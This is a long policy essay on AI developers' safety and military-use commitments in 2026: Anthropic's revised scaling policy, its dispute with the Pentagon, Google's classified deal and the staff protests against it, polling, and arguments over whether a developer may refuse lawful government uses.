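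Many people had understood it differently. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the framework was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Williams and Freund blame Anthropic for failing to correct that impression.

A less discussed explanation is that Anthropic loosened some of its rules just as they were about to apply. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), an amendment of May 14, 2025 narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled engineer trying to steal a model. Anthropic put that standard into effect the same month. On February 10, 2026, it decided that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The rewrite two weeks later replaced that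 threshold with a higher one.

Anthropic may have learned only at that point that the old rules were badly designed. Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so would subject the company to a burdensome requirement. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has found a flaw in its rule or no longer wants to follow it. Even without pressure from investors or officials, Anthropic had a motive to change the old rules, which could have stopped it from training its next model.

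In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any developer can do that, so the clarification did not restore the old promise.

### Why the two limits held

Two days after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The same leaders made both decisions, so Anthropic's general willingness to keep its commitments doesn't easily explain the difference.

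Cost probably explains much of why some commitments changed and others held. The Pentagon contract was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue, though the threatened blacklisting put much more at risk. If Anthropic had paused training for a long time, it could have lost its place among the leading developers, and with it most of its business.

Anthropic also saw different benefits in its commitment to pause and its two limits on military use. It argued that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful companies. That argument also applies to the limits, because OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon. But Anthropic could refuse those uses and still sell its models, do safety research and influence other developers, whereas a long pause might have prevented all three.

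The two commitments also differed in how Anthropic could change them. It could rewrite its framework whenever its board agreed, but the two limits were part of a negotiation with the Pentagon, so both the Pentagon and the press would immediately notice any concession. The limits also named particular uses, while the promise to pause depended on uncertain tests and on Anthropic's own judgement of how much risk was acceptable.

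Conviction may have helped the limits hold too, since Anthropic's leaders accepted serious commercial risk to keep them. But conviction can also lead a developer to drop a commitment. Karnofsky and his colleagues believed that their rewrite would make AI safer.

### Customers and shareholders

Consumers reacted quickly to the dispute. Amodei told his employees that Claude was second in the app store by early March. The surge came after Anthropic's refusal, so it can't have caused the refusal, but it may have made it easier for the company to hold its position in the following weeks. An app store ranking measures recent downloads, not how many people cancelled a ChatGPT subscription or were still paying for Claude six months later.

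Business customers, who provided most of Anthropic's revenue, were more nervous, and many contacted the company with doubts after the blacklisting. A developer that refuses a government may therefore gain public support but lose some of the customers it depends on most.

Shareholders have mostly asked for information. After Google removed its pledge in 2025, Zevin Asset Management filed a resolution at Alphabet, Google's parent company, requesting an evaluation of how Alphabet checks whether customers use its products for surveillance, censorship or military purposes in ways that harm human rights in conflict zones. The resolution did not call on Alphabet to restore the pledge or refuse any contract.

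Activists had tried something similar at Amazon for five years. According to ESG Investor, Investor Advocates for Social Justice supported a yearly proposal asking Amazon to look more carefully at who buys its AI and how they use it. For the last three of those years, the proposal also covered Project Nimbus, which provides cloud and AI services to Israel's government and military. Aaron Acosta, who works for the group, said Amazon never agreed to meet.

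At Alphabet, outside shareholders can't pass such proposals if Larry Page and Sergey Brin both oppose them, because the two founders hold just over half the votes through a special class of shares. Anthropic's public shareholders would face a similar obstacle. Alphabet's directors could safely ignore a large minority vote, though it might embarrass them.

Secrecy makes it harder for shareholders to apply pressure. Sam Jones of the Heartland Initiative, a human rights group that works with investors, expects government contracts to be too opaque for shareholders to learn much about how armies use AI. A pension fund, for example, can't easily press Google about a classified project if it can't confirm that the project exists.

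### Staff protests in 2026

Employees had more information than shareholders and tried to influence Google before it signed its classified agreement. On February 26, the day before Hegseth's deadline, staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter asking their leaders to stand with Anthropic. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* reported more than 160 signatures from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI by that evening, some anonymous. The total later passed 330.

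At first, fewer than one in a thousand of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees had signed, and perhaps one in 250 at OpenAI. These shares understate the signatories' importance, because a few hundred AI researchers are much harder to replace than a few hundred randomly chosen employees of a large company. But OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the next day.

A research scientist who has since left Google DeepMind published an account of his attempt to stop Google from doing the same. In late February he organised a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. About 250 people in Google's AI divisions signed it within a day or two. Dean, Hassabis and Google DeepMind as an organisation had all signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

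The researcher then asked colleagues to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic. Dean signed it, which made him the only senior Google executive to back Anthropic publicly. Google did not file a brief of its own. The researcher thought its lawyers should have filed one, because a government that could blacklist Anthropic could later threaten Google in the same way.

He also wrote a 25-page proposal that Google could offer the Pentagon as an alternative to "all lawful uses". It would have required human control over each attack but allowed missile defence. It would also have forbidden using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would have checked that the military complied, and a panel of seven senior employees would have advised on contracts. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful uses", Google would have asked to see the legal memoranda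 and refused any use that broke its standards.

On April 1 he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who referred him to two senior policy staff. Members of their teams liked it but told him an answer would take months. Google signed the agreement before he got an answer. Several managers had assured him that the company would never accept such a deal, and it did not announce the deal internally. He had also signed the letter from more than 600 employees against classified work. He resigned over the agreement and knew of only one other person who had resigned over it.

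This is one participant's account, and he admits that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations. The main public events, including the court brief and the deal, are well established. His explanation for the failure is less certain. He infers from the lack of binding limits in the final contract that none of Google's most valuable people threatened to resign. But someone may have made that threat without success, or the Pentagon may have refused every limit Google proposed.

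The protests did have some effect on the Pentagon. According to the New York Times, Google employees' signatures on the court brief added to some officials' fears that the company might withdraw later, as it had from Project Maven. Those fears may have slowed the talks. They could also have weakened Google's bargaining position, since a supplier that wants to seem dependable has a reason to accept terms that leave it no veto. Nobody has confirmed that, but it might help explain why Google got weaker limits than OpenAI.

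### Why the protests worked in 2018 but not in 2026

Google's staff seem to have pushed less hard in 2026 than in 2018. Thousands signed a letter in 2018 and dozens resigned, while the largest known letter in 2026 had a little over 600 signatures, even though the company had grown. Protest had also become riskier, because Google had fired employees who demonstrated against Project Nimbus. Employees who remembered the firings might have agreed with the 2026 letter but not signed it.

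The government had also become more threatening. When Google was deciding whether to abandon Project Maven, it stood to lose a contract worth about $9 million and some goodwill at the Pentagon. By April 2026, Google had seen how the administration treated Anthropic, held many other government contracts, and was fighting the Justice Department over alleged monopolies. There is no public evidence that any official threatened Google, so fear of punishment is a plausible but undocumented explanation.

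The Pentagon's ability to buy elsewhere is only a limited explanation for Google's change in position since 2018. Google's refusal that year did not stop the project either, because Palantir took it over. In 2026 the Pentagon needed new suppliers quickly to replace Claude, which should have given Google more bargaining power than in 2018.

Google changed its rules between the two protests. Staff won a written ban in 2018, and until Google removed it in February 2025, they could have accused the company of breaking it. The later protesters had to argue against a policy that required only that the benefits outweigh the risks. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) described the revised principles as the guide for its work, so executives could present the Pentagon deal as consistent with company policy. Removing the ban may have had its greatest effect a year later, when it left the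 protesters without a clear rule to cite.

The two contracts also gave employees different things to object to. In 2018 engineers knew that their software would analyse drone footage. The 2026 agreement covered any lawful government purpose on classified networks, so employees could not point to a particular weapon or target. Managers could say that the model might only translate documents, and neither they nor the engineers would find out whether that was true.

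One episode from the same winter supports this last explanation. On February 11, 2026, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg News showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review. Even without a written ban, Google could apparently still turn down a project that was obviously connected to weapons. But it withdrew two weeks before the government punished Anthropic, and it might have decided differently afterwards.

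## Should a developer be able to refuse lawful government uses?

When a developer keeps a limit on military use, people often argue about three questions as if they were one. The first is whether the developer may refuse to supply its model for a lawful use. The second is whether the government may then stop buying from it. The third is whether the government may punish the refusal beyond ending its own purchases.

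### Yes, yes and no

Someone can consistently answer yes to the first two questions and no to the third. Suppose a caterer won't serve alcohol at the mayor's receptions. She may turn down the work and he may hire someone else, because nobody has to sign a contract on terms they dislike. It doesn't follow that he may order every company with a city contract to stop buying her lunches. He would need a further reason for that, such as evidence that her food makes people ill.

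Several people involved in the dispute took roughly this position. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms but offered to help it move to another supplier. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free" to choose its vendor but ruled against the wider measures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) states that Congress had given the Pentagon "substantial power" over supply chain risks, but it still asks for the designation to be suspended. The D.C. Circuit lists Alan Rozenshtein among those who filed briefs for Anthropic, although he had thought the government had the slightly better argument for using the Defense Production Act.

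Even the government's only outside supporter in that court accepts part of this. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute says a company may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he objects to a company staying inside military systems while keeping its limits on use. The disagreement is therefore about whether a supplier may keep selling on restricted terms, and what the government may do to one that insists on them.

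It is sometimes unclear whether a government is declining to buy from a developer or punishing it. An army that distrusts a certain steel can forbid its use in tanks, and keeping Claude out of contractors' Pentagon work is arguably the same kind of purchasing decision. Forbidding those contractors to use Claude for their own payroll is punishment. The ban at civilian agencies falls in between, because the government was only refusing to buy, but those agencies had no objection to Anthropic's terms.

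### The government's case

The argument from accountability is that people who decide how a country fights should answer to its voters, and company executives don't. Thayer concludes that the terms of war should be set by "those most accountable to the American people and not by profit-seeking corporations". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief, not to a technology company, according to WFMD.

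Both premises are sound, and Anthropic itself said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But a supplier that declines a use doesn't command anyone, and the military can still carry out the operation with another tool. Voters also can't hold officials accountable for things they haven't heard about. In a September survey by the Institute for Global Affairs and YouGov, reported in Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026), only 8 percent of Americans had heard "a lot" about the military's use of AI in the Iran war. This weakens the argument but doesn't justify leaving the decision to developers, because voters know even less about a private contract and can't vote out a chief executive.

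A second argument is that the limits are unnecessary because the law already forbids the worst uses. Officials had said this about mass surveillance of Americans, and Hegseth told senators in May, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." If so, a supplier's extra rules add only delay and disputes over their meaning.

The law may not cover the worst uses, which weakens the case against letting developers refuse. Buying and analysing Americans' location data may be legal, and Pentagon policy restricts autonomous weapons without banning them. Human decisions can also be rushed. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told a congressional hearing that the Pentagon reported striking more than 3,000 targets in the first week of the war. That averages about 18 an hour. Many teams work at once, so each target may have had a careful review, but knowing that humans made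 the decisions isn't enough to establish how much time they had.

Officials also argued that a supplier's limits could get soldiers killed. If a unit relies on a model for a task that the model refuses or the supplier has forbidden, the unit may fail when it has no time to find a substitute. At the May hearing, Judge Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

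However, Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and a contract clause can't make a deployed model freeze in the middle of a battle. Katsas's worry about unpredictability also applies to every supplier's model. It supports one of Anthropic's limits, since an unpredictable model does the most harm when no human can overrule it. The argument is stronger against refusals that a developer trains into a model without telling the buyer, so it justifies a duty to disclose and test refusals, but not, by itself, a contract for all lawful uses.

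Thayer is most persuasive about dependence. He says a company can't expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". A term that was harmless when the Pentagon had other options can tightly constrain it once its software, training and staff depend on one product. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, which supports his point.

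But the two limits had been in the Pentagon's terms with Anthropic from the start, and the Pentagon chose to build on Claude anyway. It could reduce its dependence by paying for a second supplier, and it eventually did. Dependence is therefore a good reason to avoid relying on one restricted supplier, but a weaker reason to punish that supplier for terms the buyer had accepted.

### The developer's case

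Developers can argue that, like other sellers, they are free to refuse a sale, and that a buyer that can go elsewhere loses nothing it was entitled to. Four trade associations made a version of this argument in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They said that turning a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding endangers practices that have brought the government modern products for decades.

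Many people think a military contract should be different from other contracts. One voter in Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to use forks right-handed. Another said that a company that had accepted $200 million couldn't decide "afterwards" how the government would use its technology. The second objection would be a good one if Anthropic had added its limits after signing, but it hadn't. The fork comparison draws on the intuition that people should be able to use what they own as they like, but the Pentagon was buying access to a service under a licence, and software licences commonly restrict use.

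The argument from expertise is that the developer knows where its model fails. Amodei made this argument in his emails to the Pentagon, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven when Google's staff protested against it, unexpectedly sided with him. Shanahan wrote that he was more sympathetic to Anthropic than he had been to Google. He called Anthropic's limits "reasonable" and said that large language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Refuses to Bend to Pentagon on AI Safeguards*.

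The Pentagon can reply that a developer's expertise entitles it to warn the military but not to overrule it. The military runs its own tests, knows its missions better than any supplier, and may reasonably accept a risk that a developer wouldn't. Developers have also helped create the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* (2026) described experts' frustration that years of industry marketing had persuaded the government to use AI for high-stakes tasks. Still, a developer's warning that its product isn't good enough is more believable than its marketing, because the warning goes against its commercial interest. The argument from expertise covers only weapons, and only until models become reliable enough.

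On surveillance, Amodei instead argued that the law had not caught up with AI. If lawmakers never considered a practice, its legality doesn't mean they approved of it. A developer that waits for Congress to act may help build a surveillance system in the meantime.

One reply is that Congress, rather than a company, should fill gaps in the law. *Americans Agree*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, praised Anthropic's refusal but asked whether Americans want their fundamental rights to "depend on the terms of service of powerful technology companies". The next company might write worse terms, or none. This is a convincing argument for legislation, but it doesn't justify making developers sign contracts allowing these uses in the meantime. A contract limit applies only to one supplier's product, so the government can still use others, and Congress can pass a law whenever it wants a uniform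 rule.

The last argument concerns only punishment. People who build AI models are often the first to learn of the models' dangers, and fewer companies will speak about those dangers if doing so can lose them far more than one contract. The trade associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the risk. In a brief to Lin's court, 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people best able to foresee misuse.

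Anthropic was not silenced. The D.C. Circuit's judges noted in April that the company had not shown any chilling of its speech during the case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But Anthropic could withstand the dispute better than most developers. Smaller companies are the most likely to withhold warnings, and nobody can count how many they withhold.

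Support for Anthropic from retired military leaders is some evidence against the claim that treating suppliers with restraint would endanger soldiers. Newsday (2026) reported that 22 former senior military officials, including former service secretaries, had asked Lin's court to block the designation. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, backed Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. However, they were opposing the punishment, so they might not have accepted the two limits if they had been negotiating the contract.

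### What the public thinks

Polls are relevant to the accountability argument because officials claim to speak for the public. Three surveys from early 2026 asked about the dispute directly: ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted for the technology policy think tank; a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist; and Change Research's survey of registered voters.

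| Poll | Choice offered | Developer's side | Government's side | Democrats on the developer's side | Republicans on the developer's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF, February 25 | Companies may restrict uses, or must give the military full access | 53% | 29% | 58% | 43% |
| YouGov, March 6–9 | Companies may restrict military use, or the military may use the tools any way it wants | 44% | 25% | 64% | 24% |
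| Change Research, March 8–12 | Anthropic's position or Hegseth's | 47% | 31% | 78% | 14% |

The developer's side led in every poll, but Democrats and Republicans were much further apart in March. Trump had attacked Anthropic in the meantime, so some Republicans may have followed his lead. The wording may also matter, because ITIF's question gave surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples, while Change Research's named Hegseth, which invited people to answer according to their opinion of him. Among military families, Anthropic led 44 percent to 35.

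In ITIF's poll, 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about the argument. Among those who had heard about it, 50 percent called penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35 percent called it necessary. In the same poll, 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to force a company to comply, while 35 percent supported it. Most Republicans were in favour.

Voters' views also depend on the use. In a poll published by Demand Progress, an advocacy group that opposes government surveillance, 53 percent of voters said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access for military operations. Sixty-six percent, including a small majority of Republicans, said the same about analysing citizens' personal data.

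Pollsters have rarely separated the three questions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 2,200 adults what the government should do if a company refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Forty-one percent chose negotiating, 16 percent chose banning the company from doing business in the United States, and 12 percent chose compelling it. The other 31 percent were unsure. The options did not include the most ordinary response, buying from another company.

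Public support for company limits does not mean that people trust the companies. In ITIF's poll, 14 percent trusted AI companies most with decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military, while 22 percent chose an independent review board. By September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people tended to doubt that AI companies would manage the technology responsibly on their own, and that more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. The public seems to like the idea that a company can refuse the government and that the government can restrain a company.

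### A developer with no rivals

A developer's freedom to refuse is easiest to defend when the buyer has alternatives. Suppose that only one developer's model can spot a new kind of attack on the electricity grid, and the developer won't let the military use it. The developer's judgement then decides whether the country can defend itself against the attack. In that case, the developer may have to lose the freedom to refuse.

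Governments can take private property for roads when the owner won't sell, but they need legal authority, have to pay, and can be challenged in court. A similar rule for AI could let the government demand a model for a specific emergency under a statute Congress wrote for that purpose. The government would have to prove that no other model could do the job. The order should also cover only that emergency, because a government that needs a model to protect the power grid doesn't therefore need it to profile Americans.

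Such a rule would still not justify punishing a developer for refusing. Compulsion at least gets the government the model, while blacklisting the only capable supplier deprives it of a model it says it can't do without. Hegseth threatened both in the same meeting, though only compulsion could have met the need he described.

Compulsion could also harm the public. If the developer were right that the model was too unreliable, the order would put a dangerous system into use over the objection of the people who understood it best. An independent technical review before the order took effect would reduce that risk, though there might be no time for one in an emergency.

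The 2026 dispute was easier than this case. Claude was difficult to replace on classified networks, but xAI had agreed to supply them before Hegseth issued his ultimatum. Mother Jones reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, later wrote that Grok had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the Iran war. Stanley was helping to argue for the importance of Musk's data centres, so he had a reason to overstate Grok's role. But if he was even roughly right, the Pentagon had an alternative to Claude for some of its most sensitive work within days of the break.

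### A developer whose politics you dislike

Many people who support Anthropic also dislike mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so they may be defending that cause rather than a developer's right to refuse lawful uses. Two hypothetical refusals of lawful uses can test this. In the first, a developer refuses to let immigration officers use its model to find people who have lived in the country illegally for more than ten years. In the second, a developer refuses to let military hospitals use its model for anything connected with abortion. Few readers will sympathise with both refusals.

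If the three answers are sound, they apply to both companies. Either company may refuse and may lose the contract, but the government may not order other businesses to shun it. On a similar principle, the American Civil Liberties Union represented the National Rifle Association in *Vullo* despite disagreeing with it about guns, and later filed a brief in Anthropic's case (ACLU, 2026).

The principle is easier to accept with two qualifications. A right to refuse uses does not include a right to refuse people, so a developer could not exclude veterans of one religion and call this a usage policy. The government's right to stop buying is also limited. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which Lin cited, the Supreme Court extended free speech protection to a rubbish collector who said that a county had ended his contract because he criticised its officials. Officials may drop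 a supplier whose terms get in their way, but dropping one only because they dislike its opinions is much harder to defend.

A usage limit often expresses an opinion, so it is hard to tell whether a government is objecting to the opinion or to the practical effect of the limit. A useful check is whether it would drop a politically friendly supplier with the same limit. If an administration tolerated a ban on helping military hospitals with abortion but cancelled a contract over a ban on finding immigrants, practical needs would be unlikely to explain the difference.

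The principle becomes uncomfortable if the whole industry shares the same politics. If five leading developers all refused to help with immigration enforcement, the government could not buy a capable model for a task that voters had elected it to perform. It would face the same problem as a government with one supplier, and the remedy should be the same: a public law with compensation and judicial review, or a model of its own. Competition law might also apply if the developers had agreed to refuse.

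### May investors press a company to change its mission?

Investors have a better claim to influence a developer than customers do, because they own part of it. The economist Milton Friedman made the classic argument in a 1970 essay, writing that managers who spend shareholders' money on social causes are in effect imposing taxes and deciding how to spend the proceeds, although nobody elected them. Thayer's objection to a "private veto" is similar, with voters in place of shareholders.

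But Friedman allowed for owners who set up a corporation for another purpose, such as a hospital or a school. People who buy shares in a public benefit corporation have been told its purpose in advance, so they can hardly complain that managers are misusing their money by pursuing it. Similarly, the Pentagon could hardly complain that it had never seen the two limits.

The same three answers apply fairly well to investors. Directors may refuse an investor's request to weaken a safety commitment. The investor may vote against them, sell its shares or decline to invest more. It should not use unrelated leverage, such as control over the company's chip supply.

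Changing a company's mission needs more justification than changing how the company pursues it. An investor may reasonably argue that a particular safety test is useless, or that a stricter limit would serve the mission better. But if investors and managers agree to drop the mission, they are giving up a promise made largely to benefit other people, who have no part in the negotiation. At OpenAI, the attorneys general partly represented those people, and the final terms protected the mission better than those OpenAI first proposed. An investor who wants to change the mission should have to make the case openly, to someone whose job is to represent the public.

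A company's leaders shouldn't be immune from pressure. A mission can be mistaken, and founders can use it as an excuse for poor decisions. The more firmly founders control the votes, the harder they are to correct. Anthropic's founders are as well protected from investors who might want to strengthen its commitments as from those who might want to weaken them.
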